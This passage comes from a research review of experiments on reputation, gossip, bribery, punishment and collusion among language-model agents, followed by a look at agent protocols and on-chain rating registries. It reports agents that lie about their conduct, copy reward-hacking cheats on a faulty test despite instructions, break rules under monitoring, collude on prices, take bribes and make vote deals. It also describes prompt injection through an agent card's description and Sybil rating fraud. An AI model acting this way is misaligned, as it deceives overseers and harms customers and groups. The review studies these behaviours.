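Agents cooperated much more in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where they wrote the records themselves. In each round of the donation game, a donor either helps a recipient or refuses. The recipient then publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from approval to condemnation. Later donors can read all the messages, along with their own past experiences and reflections. No two agents meet twice, and each agent has instructions to pursue its own long-term interest.

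Zhu and colleagues compared these agents with others that made decisions the same way but had no gossip. Each population ran on a single model, and each agent acted as donor four times. The table shows how often donors helped in games with no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
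| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Results for the last three models varied a lot across the five runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. Some of their populations probably cooperated while others collapsed.

Much of this cooperation seems to be strategic. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help if they knew when the game would end, even with gossip, and they helped more when future points counted for more. Some of the other models cooperated even with a known end, although theory predicts that selfish players would not.

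A donor in this game might help because the recipient deserves it or because others may hear about a refusal. Jung and colleagues separate these reasons with two single-round tests, one varying the partner's public reputation score and the other varying whether others can observe the agent. Without this separation, high cooperation doesn't prove that agents reward those who helped others.

In their gossip, most models praised donors who helped. After a refusal, reasoning models mainly criticised the donor, while most messages from the other models were neutral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use gossip more actively to discourage refusals. But GPT-4o Mini, Llama 4 and the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek still cooperated at least 94% of the time, so harsh criticism does not seem necessary for cooperation.

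*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examines which social norms models follow when they assign reputations in a donor game. In a mixed population, if one model judges a refusal to help as justified and another judges it as bad, agents could read the same log and still disagree about whom to help, as players with private opinions do in game theory.

### Simple ratings and false reports

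To test whether the written messages mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents had no shared understanding of what the digits meant. Even when agents knew that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than they did with written gossip.

A written message contains information that a digit leaves out, such as what the donor did, how strongly the recipient disapproves and what it expects of others. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped. A rating with a short factual description might work just as well.

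Gossip can also be false, and the recipient loses nothing by lying. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of false gossip by adding two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than these two. Agents compared the messages with their own experience and gave less weight to accusations they considered false. An agent that has helped someone and then reads a message saying it refused knows that the message's author is lying.

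This defence is limited because an agent can check only the few interactions it took part in. Two attackers may also be much easier to detect than a larger group whose members sometimes help and sometimes lie. The false reports could have lowered everyone's earnings, even though ordinary agents earned more than the attackers.

In another test, donors reported on their own behaviour. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth, while weaker models sometimes refused to help but claimed they had. These lies eventually reduced the weaker models' earnings.

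Zhu and colleagues also added a single agent that always refused to help and never wrote gossip. Other agents helped it less and less as reports of its refusals spread, which is clear evidence that they used the record to treat individuals differently. However, the agent's silence made their task easier. The recipient writes the report in this game, so a free rider could normally complain about everyone who refused to help it, and other agents would have to decide whether each complaint was fair.

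### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways to show that gossip works better than a list of past moves.

| | Vallinder and Hughes | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in a population | one | several | one |
| Record | up to three past donations | moves and points from three rounds | written judgements of donors |
| Same partner again | never | possible | never |
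| Help with planning | agents write a strategy, and new ones read successful strategies | no strategies or reflections carried over | agents reflect on past rounds |
| Response to a bad record | give less | defect | refuse to help |

The mix of models may matter most. Agents that run on the same model are likely to judge behaviour similarly and to expect similar behaviour from others. In *CoopEval*, a cooperative model had to play with models that often started by defecting.

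Differences in instructions seem less important. Zhu and colleagues gave some of their agents an explanation of the game's equilibria, which amounts to telling them that cooperation can benefit them. Removing this explanation or the agents' memory of their reflections made some weaker models cooperate less, but neither the explanation nor the memory was the main cause of cooperation.

A bad record also has different consequences in the three experiments. Refusing to give to a free rider in a donor game hurts nobody else, but withholding a contribution in *CoopEval*'s three-player public goods game hurts any cooperative player as well as the free rider. That may be one reason why reputation had so little effect there.

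None of these experiments let agents choose their partners. Agents that can cut ties can isolate an exploiter without defecting, so their own records stay clean. This would avoid the main weakness of image scoring under first-order records. But an excluded agent can't show that a bad report was false or that its behaviour has changed.

The best way to compare forms of record would be to keep the same mixed population and the same game, and show agents the same events as a list of moves, a rating or a written judgement.

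### When a group has a reputation

Agents often know more about a partner's group than about the partner. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested when agents favour their own group, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main experiments, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other.

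Chen then measured favouritism in single decisions, as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to a member of the other group. In one version, agents had to give away all ten points. In the other, they could keep points for themselves, so giving more left them with less. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Effect of group label when giving is free | Effect of label when giving is costly | Added effect of ten rounds of history when giving is costly |
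|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

When agents could not keep the points themselves, a label alone could make them give almost everything to their own group. Once they could keep the points, the label mattered much less and the history mattered more. The earlier findings on model names as labels may therefore not carry over to situations where agents must give something up to favour their own group, because the agents in those games gave up nothing by doing so.

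The history also made agents more generous overall. Without it, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With it, agents on every model except GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1 nano kept at most 2.8.

Favouritism extended to strangers with the same label, who had not yet played with anyone. A group's past behaviour can thus give new members a reputation before they have acted. This could be a problem for agents that share a model or an owner, since a few bad experiences with some might affect how others treat the rest.

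Chen also invented histories to control what agents saw. When these histories showed the groups treating each other equally, favouritism almost disappeared in all fifteen OpenAI models. When they showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, the agent did so too. GPT-6 Astra, which had split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real interactions, also responded strongly to an invented history of favouritism. It may therefore have split points evenly after real interactions because its own groups showed no favouritism to copy, rather than because it ignores what others do.

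Chen interprets this as conformity: agents do what they have seen their group do. Reciprocity could produce some of the same results. An agent whose group favours its own members also receives more points from them, so it may be repaying them. An agent that favours strangers in its group cannot be repaying those individuals, but it could still be repaying the group. A history in which the agent watches gifts between others but receives none would help to separate these explanations.

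Individual records can override the group's reputation. Chen had agents choose between a stingy member of their own group and a generous member of the other. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. In a separate test, after one member of their group was disgraced, agents gave less to that member but did not treat the rest of the group differently. In another test, after members of an agent's own group persecuted it, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or compensation.

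The size of these effects depends on the prompt, especially in smaller models. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. In the nine stronger models, history produced favouritism of more than 2 points under all four wordings of the prompt.

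## When free riding, bribes and punishment are visible

Fines let a group respond to one free rider without withholding contributions from everyone else. But whoever imposes the fines can accept bribes in exchange for leniency. Making the bribes public might deter them, but it may also show everyone that free riding goes unpunished. Experiments with people and with language model agents have found both effects.

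### Bribery among people

Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes corruption as small-scale cooperation that undermines cooperation on a larger scale. Two people who exchange a bribe cooperate with each other but harm the group, much as family members do in nepotism.

In 2017, Muthukrishna and three co-authors tested this idea with 274 people in Canada. Groups of four to seven played a public goods game in which each player received 10 points per round, and the software chose a new leader at random every round. The leader could punish members. In the bribery version, members could also offer points to the leader, who then decided for each member whether to accept the offer, punish or do nothing. Contributions were 25% lower when bribery was possible.

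The leader's incentives explain why. A point in the shared pot returned 0.3 or 0.6 points to the leader, depending on the condition, while a point offered as a bribe was worth a full point. A selfish leader therefore gains more by punishing people who don't pay bribes than people who don't contribute. Leaders with more power to punish were about twice as likely to accept bribes.

The researchers then tried two kinds of transparency. Under partial transparency, everyone saw what the leader had contributed. Under full transparency, they also saw each member's contribution and bribe, without names, and what the leader did in response. The table gives the change in contributions, in standard deviations, compared with the bribery game without disclosure.

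| Setting | Partial transparency | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, low return | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Strong leader, low return | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Weak leader, high return | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Strong leader, high return | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Transparency clearly backfired in only one of the eight cases, when leaders were weak, the return was low and players saw only the leader's contribution. Full transparency helped in three of the four settings, and in one it restored contributions almost to their level without bribery. Muthukrishna suggests that people learn from disclosure what others actually do, which discourages bribery only if they already disapprove of it and can act on their disapproval. Where leaders can't punish effectively and contributing earns little, people mainly learn from disclosure how large a bribe to pay.

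### Bribery among language model agents

Baltaji and Varshney adapted this game for agents and ran 4,320 games of 15 rounds each. In each game, all the agents ran on either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. Two of their changes matter for reciprocity. The same agent stayed leader for the whole game, so members could build a relationship with it, and the leader could accept a payment and still fine the payer.

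The games came in three versions: one without payments, one where members could offer points to the leader or to each other, and one that also included a scripted free rider. This fifth player contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point in every round. The researchers instructed the leader to maximise its own earnings, to maximise the group's earnings as well, or to put the group first if the two conflicted. They also varied the return on contributions and the leader's budget for fines.

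Payments between players cancel out in the group's total, so group earnings depend only on contributions and fines. Five players who keep everything earn a total of 50 points a round. If they all contributed everything and the leader fined nobody, their total would average 125 across the three returns. The table shows group earnings per round when the history of contributions, offers and fines was hidden from members or shown to them. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

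| Model and leader's goal | No scripted free rider: hidden → shown | Change | Scripted free rider: hidden → shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | 84.7 → 78.5 | −7.3%* | 72.2 → 61.2 | −15.2%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own and group | 79.7 → 78.5 | −1.5% | 66.7 → 58.5 | −12.4%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 91.8 → 90.0 | −2.0% | 74.7 → 72.1 | −3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | 73.7 → 76.5 | +3.7% | 60.7 → 58.0 | −4.5%* |
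| Claude Haiku 5.5, own and group | 72.4 → 73.0 | +0.8% | 60.2 → 56.5 | −6.1%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 63.2 → 69.0 | +9.1%* | 61.5 → 56.2 | −8.6%* |

Without the scripted free rider, disclosure had no consistent effect. Even the 7.3% fall is weak evidence, because it would not remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. With the free rider, earnings fell in all six cases, significantly in five.

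Members' contributions show how much the effect of visibility depends on the behavior that is revealed. The next table gives the average contribution of ordinary members, out of 10 points, in GPT-5.6 Luna groups whose leader pursued its own earnings.

| Version of the game | History hidden | History shown |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Optional payments | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Optional payments and a scripted free rider | 6.3 | 3.2 |

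When bribery was impossible, contributions were slightly higher with the history shown, though the researchers did not test this difference. When members could see someone pay the leader and contribute nothing, showing the history halved contributions. The changes went in the same directions under Luna's other two leader goals, though some were small. This is consistent with agents responding to the behaviour they see, as in the earlier model of declining contributions.

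### How much harm one free rider does

A free rider lowers group earnings even if nobody reacts, because its own contribution is missing. To separate this direct loss from the harm caused by other agents' reactions, Baltaji and Varshney calculate an "excess loss":

excess loss = D − (ρ − 1/5)c

Here D is the fall in earnings per player per round after the scripted free rider replaces an ordinary member, c is what an ordinary member contributed before, and ρ is the return. Suppose each member used to give 6 points and the return is 0.5. Removing one contribution lowers the group's total earnings by 1.5 × 6 = 9 points, or 1.8 per player. If earnings fall by 4 points per player, the excess loss is 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 points per player.

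In Luna's groups, the excess loss ranged from 2.3% to 9.0% of previous earnings with the history hidden and from 10.9% to 16.5% with it shown, depending on the leader's goal. In Claude Haiku's groups, it ranged from −2.6% to 6.7% with the history hidden and from 11.6% to 13.7% with it shown. The one negative figure came from groups whose leaders put the group first. These groups lost slightly less than they would have lost from the missing contribution alone.

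This measure combines lower contributions with the points that the leader destroys through fines. Fining the scripted player only loses points because that player never changes its behaviour, but the leader cannot know this at the start.

### Two models, two kinds of failure

GPT-5.6 Luna members paid their leaders, who were more lenient toward those who paid. When the history was hidden and the leader pursued its own earnings, free riders who offered nothing were fined 7.7 points on average, compared with 1.8 for those who made an offer. Leaders told to put the group first also fined free riders less if they made an offer (0.7 points against 2.3), and disclosing the history did not eliminate this leniency. Because members chose whether to pay, other differences between the situations could explain part of the gap.

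The leader could have kept the payment and still fined the payer, so it gained nothing in that round by being lenient. It was either returning a favour or trying to secure another, as in direct reciprocity.

The exchange leaves almost everyone else worse off, often including the leader. With a return of 0.5, a member who pays the leader 1 point instead of contributing 10 gains 4 points, since contributing would have returned only 5 of the 10. The other three players lose 5 points each. The leader receives 1 point but loses 5 from the pot, so a leader who could have persuaded this member to contribute ends up 4 points worse off.

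Disclosure also seems to have encouraged bribery by making members aware of it. Payments to self-interested leaders roughly quadrupled from a low level when members could see the history. Members who had paid a leader, contributed nothing and escaped a fine did the same again 75% of the time when the history was hidden and 94% of the time when it was visible.

Claude Haiku's members rarely offered payments. Its leaders usually imposed heavier fines on those who did, but they often fined so much that the punishment itself reduced group earnings. When a leader who put the group first faced the scripted free rider, disclosure cut members' contributions from 2.2 to 1.4 points. These members did not start paying bribes, so seeing someone contribute nothing may have been enough to discourage them. In the groups whose leader pursued both goals, contributions did not fall (3.9 and 4.2 points), so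 the 6.1% drop in earnings must have had another cause, such as fines or the leader's own contributions.

### What were members reacting to?

The main limit of this experiment is that members saw their peers' and their leader's conduct at the same time. They might have contributed less because others gave little, because the leader didn't punish those who paid bribes, or because both together made contributing look foolish. Baltaji and Varshney acknowledge this and suggest disclosing different actions separately.

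Members with a hidden history could also work out the group's total from their own earnings, as in the earlier example of selective display. Disclosure therefore added only who had contributed, who had paid the leader and whom the leader had fined. But agents may not have done this arithmetic, in which case simply displaying the contributions could have changed their behaviour.

The published averages also combine results for strong and weak leaders, and for high and low returns, so we can't tell from them whether transparency helps agents in the settings where it helped people.

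*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the leader's conduct. Five agents played a public goods game with an elected manager who could punish or reward them. Workers only ever saw the total contribution. The manager's punishments were either visible to everyone with a justification, visible only to the target, or anonymous, so that the target lost points without learning who punished it or why. Before each round, agents could say how much they planned to give.

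Agents generally broke fewer promises when everyone could see the punishments. Grok 3 broke none of its promises when punishment was public, 2.6% when only the target knew and 4.3% when punishment was anonymous. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates under the same three conditions were 0%, 0.6% and 2.0%. DeepSeek V3 never broke a promise, and Qwen Plus broke about 21% under both public and anonymous punishment.

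These differences are small, and some could be due to chance, since there were only five games per setup and there are no estimates of variance. Still, they are consistent with showing how a leader enforces the rules being less harmful than showing how many peers break them. Only a direct comparison could confirm this, because the two experiments used different models and measured different outcomes.

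### Whether agents will enforce cooperation

Having a leader is one way to target free riders. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could stop cooperating with a deceptive partner, and deception died out. In the public goods game, nobody could exclude deceptive agents from the benefits, so those agents kept profiting. Peer punishment would solve this problem if agents were willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish free riders.

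In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents choose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Both groups had a shared pot, but only one allowed sanctions. Members of that group could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. Agents saw everyone's recent contributions, sanctions and earnings, but the program shuffled their ID numbers every round. They could therefore punish an agent for a low contribution in the current round, but couldn't tell whether it had also contributed little in earlier rounds.

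| Players | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% |
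| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

The reasoning models, in the bottom five rows, contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily produce cooperation and can undermine it. But the evidence that reasoning caused the lower contributions is weak. All the reasoning models came from one company, two of the five rows are based on a single run, and o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased. These models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

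Agents differed from people more consistently in how they enforced cooperation. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. A reward only moves a token from one member to another, while each punishment destroys four tokens. But a group that relies on rewards can do little to deter a determined free rider.

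Punishment may also fail to make agents contribute more. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting agents punish one another did not increase contributions at any model size, whereas it raises people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. The agents weren't retaliating either, since how much punishment an agent received had almost no relation to how much it dealt out in the next round. The study treats this as a secondary finding that needs replication.

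Central enforcement looks stronger, but some of its apparent success may come from communication. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok contributed something in 16% of rounds without a manager and in 100% with one. But the groups with a manager could also talk, and in a separate experiment by the same team, talking alone raised Grok's rate to 95%.

Agents may do better when the rules prevent cheating. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a trading experiment with 18 agents. A mediator that guaranteed every deal worked better than letting agents pay to punish cheats, and better than a court that checked complaints against public records. The study's own simulated society also favoured prevention over punishment. Mediators also worked better than reputation records in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, and they leave no defections for others to see and copy.

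### How cheating spreads through a shared record

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from a record even when nobody gains or loses from what the others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to cheat to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

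When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. In these teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. When the researcher planted the same cheat in the record and changed only its label, agents copied it far more often if it was labeled as accepted. Adding a line that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

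Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. This suggests that agents seemed to take an "accepted" label as permission, but also that the entry itself showed them a solution that worked. Even an entirely honest record could lead to some cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated, while none of the agents with an empty record did.

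An agent that copies another agent's cheating resembles the imitating agent from the theory section, which does what others do regardless of its own interests. This isn't reciprocity, because the agent is neither repaying a teammate nor punishing one. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 13.7% of the agents that cheated after a peer's message endorsing it justified their cheating as common practice, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent.

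Agents can also use shared channels to warn each other, and the timing of a warning matters. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced this number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

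Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. On a second problem, no other agent in these networks cheated, so a single cheater does not always lead others to cheat. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

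Agents may break rules even when they know someone is watching. In the study of deviance, agents had instructions not to post about their tasks in the team's chat. Those who learned that the chat was monitored broke this rule slightly more often (6.3% against 3.2%), although most of the posts came from one model.

### Why reciprocity also supports collusion

Two sellers who keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. If their profits match the prisoner's dilemma from the introduction, with a high price as cooperation and undercutting as defection, the same condition applies as before. Grim trigger sustains high prices when the continuation probability is at least 1/2, regardless of how much the customers lose.

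Visibility helps colluding sellers for the same reason that it helps other cooperators, such as a team that shares work fairly. A cartel differs from such a team in who is left outside the agreement. If a seller notices only a share m of its rival's price cuts, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + m), so hiding prices makes collusion harder to sustain.

Language model agents seem to anticipate retaliation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews experiments by Fish and colleagues in which such agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents avoided cutting prices partly because they expected rivals to cut theirs too.

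In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested which features of the agents' setup kept prices high. Agents that saw a period-by-period history, including their rival's prices, could hold prices well above the competitive level, even in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Prices moved close to the competitive level when agents saw only a summary of their own results and set prices for blocks of 25 or 50 periods at a time.

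Several things differed between these two setups, so the researchers also changed them one at a time. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the detailed history with a summary had the largest effects, while changing how agents stated their prices made little difference. Each test had only five runs, and results varied widely from run to run, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

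This result may not conflict with the memory curse, where longer histories usually reduced cooperation, because Bichler and colleagues changed what the history contained and how much detail it gave, not just how many rounds it covered. A detailed record may also help agents continue an established pattern, whether high prices or mutual defection. History length alone did make a difference in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026), where simulated sellers chose the lowest price when they saw no history and higher prices as the history grew longer. Those sellers were reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error, not language models.

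Giving agents unequal information can also disrupt collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents with the same data charged 22% above the competitive price, but only 7% above it when their data access differed. Adding sellers had a less consistent effect. The gap rose to 36% with three agents, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

Hiding a rival's prices does not always keep prices from staying above cost, because a seller can learn about its rival's prices from its own sales. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that could not, the first sometimes set a high price and the second discovered that it could profit by charging slightly less. Both prices could then stay above cost.

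Agents are less dependable partners when a deal is private and they can't respond immediately to a breach. When Seyedin and colleagues paid the elected manager a salary, three models that had never offered private deals for votes began to offer them, and two that already did offered more. But of the deals the researchers could trace from vote to reward, both sides kept their word in only 18%.

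## Deployed agents and the records kept about them

In the experiments so far, a researcher decided what each agent saw. Outside the laboratory, this depends on protocols, platforms and the agents' owners, and most of the records they keep are meant for people to read. An owner may have a complete log of an agent's actions, while other agents that interact with it see only its name and a description.

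### Records for people

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, asked 13 people at one large technology company, all of whom had built multi-agent systems, what transparency means to them. Their answers were quite different. One wanted users to know what a tool can't do. Another thought these systems were too new for that, and that developers first needed to see their inner workings to find bugs. A third wanted logs that let developers and users follow the messages between agents step by step.

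Naik and colleagues group these needs by audience: developers, users and the people responsible for governance, but not other agents. However, thirteen people at one company are too small a sample to represent the industry, and people who build tools for their own daily work have little reason to think about what a stranger's agent can see. Research on auditing has a similar focus. In *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a record that links each piece of work to the agent responsible and the evidence for it, so that an auditor can check it.

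Early policy proposals also started from oversight. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) paid more attention to how agents deal with one another. It proposed linking each agent to a person or company that answers for it, certifying claims about its behaviour, and giving it an ID that carries this information. It also proposed ways to make binding commitments, report incidents and reverse harmful actions. A counterpart could check such an ID before a deal but would normally have no access to a private activity log.

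### What one agent can read about another

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could delegate work to each other. An agent's owner publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address, and other agents read it to learn what the agent offers and how to contact it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so a client doesn't see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

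Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents all the card's fields, which include the agent's name, description, skills, provider and version. None is for the underlying model or past conduct. Owners can sign their cards cryptographically so that clients can detect later changes. But as Ghumare points out, even when the signature is valid, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed.

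A2A lets a client retrieve its earlier tasks and specify how many recent messages it wants from each, although the server may return fewer. The client can retrieve only tasks it has permission to see, and the server should not reveal whether other tasks exist. The protocol therefore supports direct reciprocity, because a client can check how an agent treated it before, but it hides the information about dealings with third parties that indirect reciprocity requires.

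The first stable version of A2A appeared in March 2026, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). Support for the protocol is broader than its use. More than 150 organisations supported it by April (Linux Foundation, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026), but *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) counts only 5 of 22 AI firms using it. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers with agent cards, of which 258 fully meet the specification.

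*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes to add the missing reputation through three registries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read and nobody can change without others noticing. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description. In the reputation registry, clients rate agents with a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime". The validation registry would hold independent checks of agents' work. The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026, but the third had no confirmed deployment by mid-May.

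| | Agent IDs proposed by Chan and colleagues | A2A agent card | ERC-8004 identity | ERC-8004 feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | the agent, who answers for it, certified claims | skills, provider, version, how to connect | number, owner's address, link to a description | ratings with labels |
| Who writes it | owners and certifiers | owner | owner or a platform | any address except the agent's owner and operators |
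| Who can read it | counterparts and overseers | anyone, with an optional fuller card for approved clients | anyone | anyone |
| Verification | certification by a trusted party | optional signature | control of the owner's address | none that a deal took place |
| Status in late 2026 | proposal | stable version since March | live since January | live since January |

### One transaction

Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs to find another agent to translate a contract. A2A has no standard registry, so the buyer must use a web address it already knows, a private catalogue or a public registry such as ERC-8004. An attacker can interfere with this search by copying a trusted agent's card and changing only the address where clients send work. The attacker can also hide instructions in the card's description, which the buyer's software may put straight into the buyer's prompt.

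Next, the buyer reads the translator's ratings. The buyer's software chooses which reviewers and labels to include, and the registry returns the average. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that this average can be meaningless because clients use the rating field for different things. Some give marks out of 5 and others out of 100, sometimes under the same label, and some enter dollars of revenue. If one client gives 4 out of 5 and another gives 86 out of 100, the average is 45, although both were satisfied. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that reputation worked poorly among laboratory agents partly because they had no way to agree on how to interpret a record.

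Even honest ratings may be out of date. Suppose the translator has 200 ratings that average 95, and its owner then switches to a cheaper model whose work earns ratings of 40. After 20 more ratings, the average is still 90. The average of the last 20 ratings alone would be 40, so a shorter history would reveal the change much sooner. The owner can also sell the identity along with its ratings. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should therefore link the operator, the model or software version, the agent's permitted tasks and the evidence of its past behaviour. Displaying the model carries a risk, since agents in earlier experiments split into factions by model label.

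The buyer then sends the contract, receives the translation and pays. It can rate the translator but doesn't have to, so a bad deal may go unrecorded. Someone who never used the translator can also rate it. The registry rejects ratings from the translator's registered owner and operators, but an owner can get around this by creating a new address. Buyers can attach proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks it.

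Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise a client before that client could rate it. In the public discussion of the standard, one participant explained that the design deliberately prevented agents from withdrawing this permission, because they would otherwise have an incentive to do so after every bad rating. A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* still required a signed authorisation but warned that this would only partly prevent spam, since agents could authorise fake clients too. The live version has dropped the requirement, so agents can no longer block ratings by withholding authorisation, but it is also easier to post ratings for deals that never happened.

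### How reliable the public ratings are

Xiong and colleagues collected all identity and feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They looked for "Sybil" reviewers, accounts that appear independent but probably belong to one coordinated group.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
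| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers wrote 96% of the feedback. The flags don't prove fraud, because the method links reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same source. Two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could look connected unless the researchers filtered out that exchange. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the kind the researchers could trace. A missing payment record doesn't prove that no deal took place, but most of the ratings there probably did not come from paying customers.

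Faking a reputation is also cheap. On all three blockchains, one more top rating would lift the median agent's average above 90. That rating costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of the rating. Lowering an average is just as easy because a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

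The designers of ERC-8004 expected some of this. In the specification, they warn against averaging ratings from all reviewers and leave it to others to build services that work out which reviewers to trust. Those services could remove extreme values and fake accounts, but few useful ratings would remain if most don't come from real deals.

The registries have kept growing. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, along with 505,567 feedback entries from only 21,872 addresses. On one blockchain, every rating came from a single address. A buyer that checks only an agent's number of ratings would not notice this.

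### Discarded names and retaliation

Human marketplaces faced the problems of easily replaced identities and distorted ratings long before agents did. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) used a game-theoretic model to study what happens when people can abandon a bad reputation by taking a new name.

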